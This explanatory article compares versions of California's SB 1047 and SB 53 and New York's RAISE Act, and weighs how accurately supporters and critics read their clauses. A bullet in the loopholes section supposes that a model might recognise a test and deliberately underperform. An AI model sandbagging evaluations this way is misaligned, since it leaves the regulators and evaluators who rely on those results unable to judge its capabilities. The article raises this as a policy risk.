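# Supporters' guides to SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act: how newsletters answered critics of state frontier AI bills

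## The three bills and the writers who argued over them

SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act are state bills on the safety of the most capable artificial intelligence models. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Newsom signed SB 53, a much narrower successor, in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December on condition that the legislature rewrite it. All three aim to prevent rare but very large harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon.

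The bills were long and technical, and a small genre of writing about them developed, mostly in email newsletters. In a supporters' guide, a writer who favours one of the bills goes through its clauses and answers its critics. The critics published their own readings, often of the same clauses, and the two sides regularly disagreed about what the bills required.

### Why state bills drew national attention

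Much of the AI industry works in California. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in the state, and the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) repeated the count. A duty on developers there reaches a large share of the field whatever other states do. Congress had passed nothing comparable, and the 2025 announcement gave federal inaction as a reason for the law and offered SB 53 as a model for the nation.

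SB 1047 was also a different kind of law from earlier state AI laws. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, contrasted it with a Utah rule that makes AI systems disclose what they are and a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, who wrote SB 1047, wanted to regulate how a company builds and tests a model before anyone uses it. This approach divided AI companies, researchers and Democrats. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic, which it would also have regulated, asked for amendments, got some of them and then gave measured support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, disagreed with Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who thought the bill would stifle innovation. Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, both California Democrats in Congress, criticised the bill, although fellow California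 Democrats had written it.

State frontier AI bills continued to draw attention after the veto of SB 1047. Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week after President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described New York and California as setting de facto rules for frontier developers across the country. Illinois has since enacted a frontier law too, which *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, discusses alongside the other two. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi and twelve co-authors expect California's choices in implementing SB 53 to matter well beyond the United States.

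### Models, training computation and open weights

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus the program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights by passing enormous amounts of data through the model. Engineers measure this work in arithmetic operations, often written "flops", and all three bills start from 10^26 operations. Kohler traces that figure to an executive order by President Biden.

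SB 1047 also put duties on operators of computing clusters, meaning data centres able in theory to perform at least 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, a cluster of exactly that size would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so several weeks is more realistic.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so the standard changes as models improve. The number of operations used in training is at best a proxy for capability. Developers can calculate it before training starts, which makes it a convenient legal test, but it tracks danger only loosely. Newsom made this a main ground for vetoing SB 1047, arguing that a smaller, specialised model might turn out as dangerous as a huge one. The drafters had anticipated the problem, at least in part. SB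 1047 told a state agency to update the threshold by regulation from 2027, while SB 53 only lets the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature.

Some developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. People often call a published model open source, though "open weights" is more exact because the training data and code may stay private. Once other people have copies, the developer can't switch them off or restore a safeguard that someone has removed.

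Anyone who copies, modifies or further trains someone else's model makes a derivative model. The most common method is fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model's weights by training it on additional data, usually at a tiny fraction of the original cost. The last version of SB 1047 divided responsibility for derivatives by cost and computation. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, had made a new covered model and took on a developer's duties. Below that threshold, the original developer had to plan for the risks of derivatives, including unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. Read literally, however, the clause on lighter fine-tuning covers only fine-tuning that costs more than $10 million, which would leave the cheap, ordinary kind outside the definition of a derivative.

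### What each bill required

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) is the text that reached Newsom's desk. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, along with the expensive fine-tunes just described. Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and publish a redacted version of its safety and security protocol, which was its own plan for testing for critical harm and reducing that risk. Before release, the developer had to assess the model and keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests.

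SB 1047 chiefly prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it held developers to reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law. The state Attorney General would enforce the bill, and could seek the large fines only where a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, but also wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if it was based on evidence.

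After the veto, Newsom convened a working group and turned to experts including Li, who had fought SB 1047. The group published its final report in June 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) presents SB 53 as an attempt to carry out that report, with a "very light-touch approach". The signed law, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), has two tiers. Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a short transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk.

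SB 53 lets the Attorney General sue a large developer that breaks its own framework or misleads the public about it, but the law doesn't set a level of safety that the framework has to reach. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so smaller ones face no fine for failing to meet their transparency and reporting duties. The law also protects employees who work on safety risks and report a serious danger. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

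The first version of New York's RAISE Act kept more of SB 1047. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it. When the Senate passed it on 12 June 2025, Gounardes (2025) likened its requirements to seat belts and airbags in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. It also covered some models made by knowledge distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, if the smaller model's computing cost exceeded $5 million. Developers had to publish a safety and security protocol and could not deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state's attorney general was to enforce the act.

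Hochul proposed replacing that entire version with California's wording, and legislators then negotiated some stricter measures back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The replacement, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the June text and adopts SB 53's structure, with a new office inside the Department of Financial Services to run it. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, found that many passages copy the California law directly. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and in November 2026 New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce it, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported.

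| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, as signed | RAISE, June 2025 | RAISE, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main size test, beyond 10^26 operations | Over $100m to train the model | Over $500m annual revenue for the full duties | Over $100m total spending on training | Over $500m annual revenue for the full duties |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties, or $500m damage | Over 50 people killed or badly hurt, or over $1bn damage | 100 or more people killed or badly hurt, or $1bn damage | Same as SB 53 |
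| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes, from 2026 | No | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Top fine for a developer | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1m per violation | $10m, then $30m | $1m, then $3m |
| Outcome | Newsom's veto, 29 September 2024 | Law since 29 September 2025 | Signed December 2025, then replaced | In force from 1 January 2027 |

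The fines in the June RAISE text, $10 million and $30 million, look like SB 1047's turned into flat sums. SB 1047 tied its fines to 10 and 30 per cent of the cost of a training run, which gives the same two figures for a $100 million run, the smallest it covered.

### The writers and their ties

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, was the most prolific of the supporters. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wanted rules based on how people use a system. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz said he thought this was backwards, because once somebody has built an unsafe system, nobody can enforce limits on its users, let alone on the system itself. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, writes the widely read blog *Astral Codex Ten*. Shakeel Hashim edits *Transformer*, a newsletter on AI policy, and earlier ran communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism, part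 of a movement that has long treated AI catastrophe as a priority. Garrison Lovely is a freelance journalist who covers the AI industry.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, was closer to the bill than any of them. Its sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored SB 1047. In California a sponsor is an outside group that promotes a bill and often helps to draft it, while the bill's author is the legislator who carries it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, already listed the fund as a co-sponsor with Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. People who read about SB 1047 in the center's own newsletter were therefore hearing from a sister organisation of one of the bill's sponsors. The fund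 was not among the sponsors of SB 53, which in September 2025 were Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project.

The critics with the most obvious interests were Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm, and Y Combinator, which backs very young companies in return for shares. Both hold stakes in AI start-ups. Hardly any start-up could spend $100 million on one training run in 2024, so most of those companies were probably exposed indirectly, through the models they built on. Jeremy Howard co-founded fast.ai, which teaches people to build AI systems, and the research company Answer.AI, and has long argued for open models. Brian Chau ran Alliance for the Future, a group that lobbied against AI regulation. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, was a fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, for much of the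 fight over SB 1047, and advised the Trump White House on AI for some months in 2025.

Ties like these are a good reason to check someone's claim about a clause, but a poor guide to whether the claim is true. They do not predict positions very well either. SB 1047 would have regulated OpenAI and Anthropic in much the same way, as developers, yet they took opposite sides on the bill.

### Checking a claim against the text of its day

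Many of the disputes were about what a bill said, and the best evidence for settling those is the right version of the bill. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047 between 7 February and 3 September 2024: the bill as introduced, ten amended texts and the final one. Two of the amended texts are three days apart. In fairness, a claim should therefore be judged against the latest version in print on the day the writer made it. If legislators deleted a clause in August, a critic who had described it correctly in April was right at the time, but one who was still repeating the description in September was wrong.

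SB 1047's definition of a covered model changed during 2024. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the 20 March text covered a model if it took more than 10^26 operations to train or could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks, and it set no cost threshold. By the summer, a newly trained model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and a cost of $100 million. A warning that the bill might cover a cheap but capable future model was therefore sound in March but no longer correct by July.

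Official summaries need the same treatment. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, set out to correct a "misconception" about the bill. It said the requirements applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. But its summary of the definitions also covered models made by fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations, with no minimum cost for the fine-tuning. The statement was true of the underlying model's cost but not of what the company doing the fine-tuning might have spent, a gap the final text closed with a $10 million minimum. The analysis also described the bill with the committee's proposed amendments included. The next printed version is dated 20 June, so someone who quoted the 5 June text at the hearing would have been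 quoting the right version.

Comparing a claim with a bill's text can show that the bill forbade releasing a model with an "unreasonable risk", but not where a court would have drawn that line or whether start-ups would have left California. Claims about effects, such as start-ups leaving, are forecasts, and most of those made about SB 1047 were never tested because the bill never took effect.

When Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, the June text became law, but the legislature still had to pass the agreed replacement. For some weeks, the law on the books was a version that everyone involved had already agreed to discard. A claim about the act from those weeks makes sense only if the writer made clear which text it was about.

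## February 2024: the first close reading and Dean Ball's critique

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and within about a week two detailed and sharply opposed readings of it had appeared. Ball (2024), in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, wrote that the bill would hold "all AI development" to the precautionary principle and "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". Mowshowitz found the piece through a link on the economist Tyler Cowen's blog. On 14 February, Mowshowitz (2024) went through the bill section by section in *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, posted on the forum LessWrong, and then answered Ball. "At least one of myself and Dean Ball is extremely mistaken," he wrote. Ball replied in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* (2024), withdrawing one of his claims and defending the rest.

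Both men were reading SB 1047 as introduced, the only version in print until 20 March.

### Which models the bill covered

The definition of a covered model had two paragraphs. The first covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", or that developers could reasonably expect to show "similar performance" on the standard benchmarks for comparing leading models. The second added any model that fell below "the relevant threshold on a specific benchmark" but was "of otherwise similar general capability". Neither set a minimum cost or company size.

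Ball thought the performance test would cover start-ups. He argued that open-source developers compete on efficiency. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, was at the frontier in 2022, and by early 2024 new open models were matching it almost weekly with a small fraction of its parameters. If the law covered models based on performance, regardless of training budget, it would reach smaller companies as costs fell. Wiener had announced that the standards would apply "only to the largest models, not startups", but the definition did not guarantee that.

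Mowshowitz answered that at most three existing models could qualify: GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Anthropic's Claude, though he wasn't sure about Claude. No open model came close. The companies that might have to worry later, he wrote, were "Mistral and Meta, not small start-ups". But Mistral was itself a French start-up less than a year old, as Ball pointed out, and it almost certainly had fewer than 50 employees.

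Mowshowitz was right about the models of February 2024, and he may even have conceded too much. He thought the bill compared a model with the best ones already on the market. The more natural reading is that a model had to match one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Wiener told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that spring that the largest models so far had probably used only about 10^25, so on that reading the bill covered no existing model.

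Ball had the better argument about the future, when the law would have applied. The law would have kept comparing new models to one from 2024, even as training became cheaper. Mowshowitz acknowledged that some open models might reach that level ("Maybe some will in the future") but treated this as a side issue. Open models have since far surpassed GPT-4.

Mowshowitz also called the definition "clear as day", but it was unclear. Ball noted that the bill never defined the "relevant threshold" or indicated what a model's general capability had to be similar to. The words "in 2024", read literally, also limited the 10^26 test to models trained that year, so the bill would have covered a much larger model trained in 2025 only through the performance comparison. By the time the Judiciary Committee analysed the bill, the paragraph with the undefined threshold was gone, and Wiener had agreed to remove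 "in 2024" from the test for size. The committee still found the definition unclear and asked who would choose the benchmarks.

Lawyers who summarised the bill for clients read it as aimed at large models. Marks (2024), in *California Senator Scott Wiener Introduced New Bill*, wrote on 15 February that it "primarily focuses on only large A.I. models". That is a fair description of the bill's emphasis, but it doesn't settle which smaller models the performance test could cover. The $100 million cost threshold, which was in the bill by July, when the law firm Orrick (2024) summarised it, addressed most of Ball's concern about efficient start-ups.

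### What a developer had to do before training

The central idea in the February text was the "positive safety determination". A developer could make one if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. Four kinds of harm counted:

- the creation or use of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with mass casualties
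- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage
- at least $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human
- other threats of comparable severity

A capability was hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The developer also had to leave a safety margin and account for what other people might do to the model after training.

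For a covered model that was not a derivative of another, the duties ran in this order:

1. Before training, the developer decides whether it can make a positive safety determination. If it can, it certifies this to the Frontier Model Division, the state office that the bill would have created, and goes straight to step 6.
2. If it can't, it protects the model against theft and misuse, builds a way to shut it down, implements all covered guidance and writes a safety and security protocol. All of this comes before training.
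3. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains, it must not start training. Otherwise it trains the model.
4. After training, it tests the model. If the results support a positive safety determination, it certifies this and goes to step 6.
5. If they don't, it puts reasonable safeguards in place before release. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm still remains, it must not release the model.
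6. From then on, it reports safety incidents within 72 hours and periodically re-evaluates its safeguards. A developer without a positive safety determination also certifies its compliance every year.

Ball described this as the precautionary principle, applied before a company had trained its model. Mowshowitz replied, "I do not see any such rule here." He considered the determination an "escape clause" that let a developer avoid the other duties, and he couldn't see why anyone would object to having one.

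This was a nearly accurate description of step 1 alone. A positive determination lifted most of the burden, and no developer had to make one. But developers did have to consider the question, because the text said they "shall determine whether" they could. In the California Legislature's version of 16 April, "shall" became "may", and the determination became the "limited duty exemption". The wording then matched what Mowshowitz had taken the bill to mean in February. In June a committee of the California Assembly proposed removing the exemption.

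But few frontier developers could have used the escape before training. Ball argued that they can forecast benchmark scores fairly well but not every specific ability, since some abilities emerge unexpectedly during training. Mowshowitz had made a similar point in his own reading of the bill, saying that if a model is worth training, its developer probably can't know in advance that it is safe. The Judiciary Committee also expected most developers to fail at this stage. A frontier model would therefore normally have gone through steps 2 and 3.

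Mowshowitz misdescribed both of those steps. He wrote that a developer who couldn't show safety beforehand could train first and certify afterwards, and that precautions came up only after a second failure ("then we talk precautions"). The precautions in step 2 came before training, as he had correctly reported earlier in the same post. He then asked, "But no one is saying you cannot train, unless I am missing something?" But paragraph (9) of the same subsection required developers to "refrain from initiating training" where an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. His summary of the subsection had left that paragraph out, although Ball's article, which he was answering, had quoted it in full.

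In his rebuttal, Ball called Mowshowitz "unambiguously wrong" on the point, and he was right. As proof, he quoted just the first three paragraphs and mentioned the rest without quoting it, so his best evidence appeared only in the previous week's article.

Paragraph (9) was still much weaker than a licensing rule. The developer judged the risk itself and needed nobody's permission to begin training, though the Attorney General could challenge that judgement in court. A company with strong security and no plan to release the model could argue that outsiders would never be able to misuse it, although the paragraph also covered harm by "the covered model itself". The paragraph probably would not have stopped many training runs, but it did ban training under certain conditions.

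Ball exaggerated in the other direction. He wrote of a "regulatory process" before training that might take months or years, and of models being "under the thumb of the State of California". The bill required a developer to prepare documents and send the state a copy of its protocol, but not to wait for approval. The duties also applied only to covered models, not to "all AI development".

Ball also described the safety standard as stricter than it was. To show how hard it would be to rule out misuse, he had GPT-4 write an email that a hacker could use to steal passwords from the staff of a wastewater plant. He then asked whether Apple could guarantee that a MacBook it hadn't built yet would never cause substantial harm. Mowshowitz objected that nobody was proposing a standard of "my product could never be used to do harm", and the bill's text supports him. The developer had to "reasonably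 exclude" a short list of very large harms, and only where a covered model made them significantly easier. One competent phishing email, which a fluent writer could produce unaided, falls well below that threshold. Ball also warned that a mistaken certification would amount to perjury, a claim that caused a much bigger argument in May.

An industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce later took the objection about training further than Ball had. It told the Judiciary Committee that developers faced a "perpetual catch-22" because they had to train a model in order to test it, but couldn't train it until they had declared it safe. The committee correctly rejected this because the bill only asked developers to determine whether they could make the declaration. It added, also correctly, that a developer who didn't make one was not required to stop. But it did not mention paragraph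 (9) there, although it had listed that duty fourteen pages earlier.

### Did the bill outlaw open models?

No clause banned open models. The bill would have set up an advisory committee on open-source AI, and its shutdown rule applied only to copies in the developer's own custody, control or possession. Anyone could still have published models below the threshold, or covered models with a positive safety determination. Ball's claim about "all new open source AI models" went well beyond the text. He partly withdrew it in his rebuttal, writing that he should have said "new open-source foundation models", meaning the large general models that other developers build on. That narrower claim was still too broad, because a new foundation model could fall below the threshold.

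A narrower but real problem remained. If a company trained an open model powerful enough to be covered and could not rule out a hazardous capability, it would have to put reasonable safeguards in place against critical harm, including harm through derivative models, before releasing it. But anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and the definition of hazardous capability included abilities that appeared only after outside experts had modified the model. It is hard to see what safeguard would have been enough.

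Ball wrote that such rules made open release "impossible", and he quoted three of them, including one to "prevent an individual from being able to use the hazardous capabilities". He left out the line just above, which governed all three and required developers to implement "reasonable safeguards and requirements" to achieve those goals. Without that line, the rules appear to require developers to guarantee the result, rather than take reasonable steps towards it.

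Mowshowitz was surprised that the bill still allowed release at this stage ("you can still deploy it at all?!") and asked what safeguards could make it acceptable. He too had overlooked a prohibition, since step 5 barred release if an unreasonable risk remained. A commenter on his LessWrong post quoted the prohibition and observed that a lot depended on the meaning of "unreasonable". Another compared AI models to chainsaws, whose makers don't have to prove that buyers can't misuse them. A third replied that selling bazookas is illegal for exactly this kind of reason, and that the bill offered a way to find out whether a given model was more like a chainsaw or a bazooka.

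Mowshowitz also answered the charge of a ban more generally. He argued that critics who say a safety requirement would ban open models are conceding that those models can't be made safe and asking for an exemption. The challenge is fair, but in making it he granted much of what worried Ball, since both men expected that a sufficiently dangerous open model would be very hard to release under the bill. Mowshowitz thought that was the purpose of a safety law, while Ball had stated at the outset his assumption that open-source AI was good for both innovation and safety.

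The two also disagreed about derivative models. Mowshowitz wrote that a derivative was "fine by default" and that most open models were derivatives. The main duties did fall on the original model's developer, but that developer had to plan for what others might make from its work, which gave it a reason not to publish. Ball was willing to accept Mowshowitz's reading of the exemption, but replied that the freedom to build on open foundation models is worth little if nobody can release one. "Fine" was also a little too generous, because the clauses on incident reports and published prices applied to covered models with no exception for derivatives. The definition also set no limit on how much further training a derivative could receive, a gap that Mowshowitz himself asked legislators to close in May.

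### Obeying every standard-setter at once

A developer without a positive safety determination had to "implement all covered guidance" before training. The February definition of covered guidance took in a great deal:

- applicable guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and from the new Frontier Model Division
- industry best practices, along with any safety standards that experts at universities or non-profits widely accepted
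- applicable safety standards from standard-setting organisations

Ball read "all" literally. "All of these things, not some," he wrote, and wondered whether the sources would never contradict each other. Mowshowitz thought this absurd, because the law doesn't ban people whenever two recommendations conflict. He expected the standards to build on NIST's, and wrote that California would review the outside standards and "decide what is applicable".

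Ball was closer to the text on this point. Mowshowitz's view of how a court would treat contradictory standards is plausible, but the review he described was not in the bill. The bill authorised the Division to issue guidance, and no clause gave it or anyone else the job of deciding which outside standards applied. Ball, however, paraphrased the first item as "anything" that NIST or the state recommended, omitting the word "applicable".

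The Judiciary Committee called the language "arguably overly vague". Wiener had left it open on purpose, since nobody could yet list the right standards or the bodies that would write them. The California Legislature's April version narrowed the definition by removing the standard-setting organisations and the academic and non-profit experts, and by limiting what was left to guidance on managing the risks of hazardous capabilities. The bill still required all the guidance within this narrower definition to be implemented.

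### Loopholes on the safety side

Mowshowitz thought the bill would do some good on balance, but he did not defend it as finished. Most of his complaints were that it was too weak. "If you want to ignore this law, you probably can," he wrote. He also generally opposed California acting as though it were the federal government.

What worried him most was a shortcut to the positive safety determination. A developer could make one if its model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than another model that already had one, or than a non-covered model that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities. Mowshowitz saw several ways for this to fail:

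- A developer could hold its own scores down, for instance by leaving relevant data out of the training.
- An earlier developer might have inflated its scores by training for the tests, so that an equally capable model would score lower just by not doing so.
- A model that recognised the test might underperform deliberately.
- The forecast of its scores, made before training, could be wrong.
- The benchmarks might not measure what matters.

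The bill's April version addressed part of this by adding that the model must not have "greater general capability" than the one it was compared with.

When he turned to Ball, though, Mowshowitz described the same shortcut as much wider than it was. He wrote that any model behind the frontier could "automatically" get a determination, and that once someone else had a substantially better model, the weaker one would count as safe. This was true only if the better model had its own determination or was a manifestly harmless, non-covered model. His reassurance to smaller companies therefore depended on the leading developers ruling out hazardous capabilities in their own models, which he expected them to find very difficult.

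He also complained that the shutdown rule covered only copies under the developer's control, so it would fail in the kind of emergency that called for it. He objected that unsafe behaviour by a model did not count as a safety incident if a user had asked for it. And he thought the bill focused on harms people could already name and would do little about abilities nobody had anticipated.

Ball called CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, "a terrible idea" with no budget. The section creating it would have taken effect only if legislators later voted to fund it. The Judiciary Committee recorded praise for CalCompute from Chamber of Progress, an industry group that opposed the rest of the bill. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that supported the bill, warned that donations from large AI companies could give those companies influence over the project.

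Ball worried that the Frontier Model Division's fees might grow into a tax on AI. The bill limited them to the reasonable cost of running the Division. Nobody knew what that cost would be, but the state could not have used the fees to raise general revenue.

### Reading for the worst case or the likely one

Several of these disputes stemmed from a disagreement about how to read a bill. Mowshowitz accused Ball of a "maximalist anti-realist reading" that assumed legislators would pass the text unchanged and officials would enforce every word. He argued that American law doesn't work that way, and that if it did, "everyone would be in jail within the week".

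Ball accepted the description of his method and defended it. He saw no other practical way to analyse a bill, especially on a subject with so little case law. He wrote that some laws are enforced to the letter, such as the rules on nuclear power plants. Where courts soften a law, they do it through litigation, which takes time and money that a young company may not have. If companies rely on official discretion for protection, that protection depends on who the officials are, and Ball expected AI to become more politically charged.

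The February text contained two clauses that helped Ball's argument, though neither he nor Mowshowitz mentioned them. The first provided that the Attorney General "shall commence a civil action" if there was reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the law. On paper, this removed much of the discretion that Mowshowitz was relying on. The second required courts to construe the act "liberally" to achieve its purposes, which made a narrow, forgiving interpretation harder to count on. However, a court could order an injunction or the deletion of a model only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The California Legislature's April version changed "shall commence" to "may bring", which gave the Attorney General the discretion that Mowshowitz had assumed.

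Neither writer kept strictly to his method. Ball left the bill's very broad definition of artificial intelligence out of his critique because he expected courts to narrow it, which is a prediction about enforcement. When Mowshowitz looked for loopholes, he imagined developers exploiting every weakness in the wording. Each was most suspicious of how the side he trusted less would use the bill, which was officials for Ball and AI companies for Mowshowitz.

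By May, Mowshowitz had moved somewhat closer to Ball's view. In *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* (2024) he called it "an excellent exercise" to imagine a law in the hands of a hostile state, because this exposes mistakes and openings for abuse, but he still thought the scenario a poor forecast. He also wanted some discretion in the law, because if a developer can satisfy a rule by following its letter and ignoring its purpose, legislators have to make the rule much stricter to get the same safety.

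That concession is about right for a bill still in committee. Changing "shall" to "may" is almost effortless before a bill passes, and a hostile reading is a good way to find the words that need changing. It is a much worse way to predict what a law will do to an industry, and Ball used it for both. From the wording of the duties, he predicted that the law would probably end American leadership in AI if it applied to every model distributed in California. Mowshowitz called that "laughable". The introduced text did not settle how far the law would reach outside the state, and no reading of its clauses could have shown whether Ball or Mowshowitz was right about the industry.

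## May 2024: answers on startups, jail and open-source models

SB 1047 drew little public attention in its first eleven weeks. In late April 2024, objections to it filled Twitter and Substack after a false claim spread that legislators had "fast-tracked" the bill. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) lists ordinary steps: introduction on 7 February, a 9–0 vote in the Judiciary Committee on 2 April and a hearing in a second committee three weeks later. The bill then went to the Appropriations Committee, which considers costs, and the Senate did not pass it until 21 May.

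In *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill*, a note Tyler Cowen published on the blog *Marginal Revolution*, Ball argued that the bill wrote science fiction into law. Howard (2024) sent the bill's authors a personal submission, *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, on 29 April. Brian Chau's group circulated a call to action, and Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, used an expletive in calling the bill a disaster. Earlier in the month, CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, had raised similar objections on behalf of businesses, warning of "significant liability risks" for developers who failed to foresee how others might misuse their models.

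Mowshowitz asked on Twitter for every objection people had and answered them on 2 May in a Q&A of about thirty questions. He then condensed it for the magazine *Asterisk* as *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, keeping the main rebuttals but dropping many of the qualifications. Several of his errors appear only in the shorter version.

His quotations match the bill's 16 April text. The California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2024) records further amendments by Wiener on 30 April, two days before the Q&A came out.

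### The exemption that nobody had to claim

According to Ball's note, the bill's "basic mechanism" was to make developers "guarantee, with extensive documentation and under penalty of perjury", that their models had no hazardous capability. Other critics assumed that nobody could train a model of any size without first getting a limited duty exemption. Mowshowitz called this a hallucination, and he was right. Under the California Legislature's April text, developers of models that were not covered didn't need an exemption, and the developer of a covered model "may determine" whether the model qualifies for one. Developers of covered models who didn't want the exemption, or couldn't honestly claim it, took on security, testing and reporting duties instead.

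A developer qualified for the exemption in largely the same way as for February's positive safety determination. The sympathetic guide *Thoughts on SB 1047* describes the exemption as a way to exclude models that met the computation threshold but could never cause massive harm. When legislators later removed the exemption, the guide's author added a note regretting the change because they thought it raised costs without improving safety.

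The *Asterisk* article was imprecise about this in two ways. Mowshowitz wrote that a developer could "apply for" an exemption, but the developer made the determination itself and certified it to the state, without needing approval. He also wrote that the developer had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model was safe, but that was the standard for a different document, the safety and security protocol. For the exemption, the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, wording that Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) also quotes from the bill the Senate passed on 21 May.

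A more serious omission was the bill's ban on starting to train a model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Ball had shown Mowshowitz that paragraph of the bill in February, and it was still in the April text, along with a matching ban on release. Neither ban appears in the Q&A's step-by-step summary or in *Asterisk*, where Mowshowitz told readers that labs were "entirely free to deploy" models without an exemption if they complied with the safety requirements. That was strictly true, but a reader would not have guessed that the requirements included a ban on release.

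### Start-ups, universities and the largest developers

Casado thought the bill would chill academic research, and Howard thought it would raise barriers for small companies. Mowshowitz wrote of academics, "It will not even apply to them. At all." Compute estimates support this for the models of 2024. AEI's *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape* estimates 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra, or about one-fifth and one-half of the bill's threshold of 10^26. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and research institutions, acknowledged in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that no openly available model had reached that threshold.

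Mowshowitz was less convincing about the bill's future effects. He wrote that it would not reach small developers "for years", but the definition of a covered model still compared new models with what 10^26 operations could produce in 2024. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, argued that this comparison was meant to keep smaller, more efficient models from escaping the costs imposed on large ones. Mowshowitz replied that its purpose was safety. In the Q&A he also imagined that in 2027 smaller companies would be training models at the level of GPT-5, and that perhaps none of them could claim the exemption in good faith. He thought the rules should apply to them anyway, because a low training cost does not make a dangerous model any safer. This is a sound argument for the clause, but it also means that smaller developers would bear the costs, as Chilson had said.

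Mowshowitz answered Howard's worry about barriers to entry by suggesting that the bill might help newcomers, because other companies would be publishing safety protocols for them to copy. But the April text did not require anyone to publish these protocols. Developers had to send them to the Frontier Model Division, which would have released only summaries of the yearly compliance reports and anonymised accounts of safety incidents.

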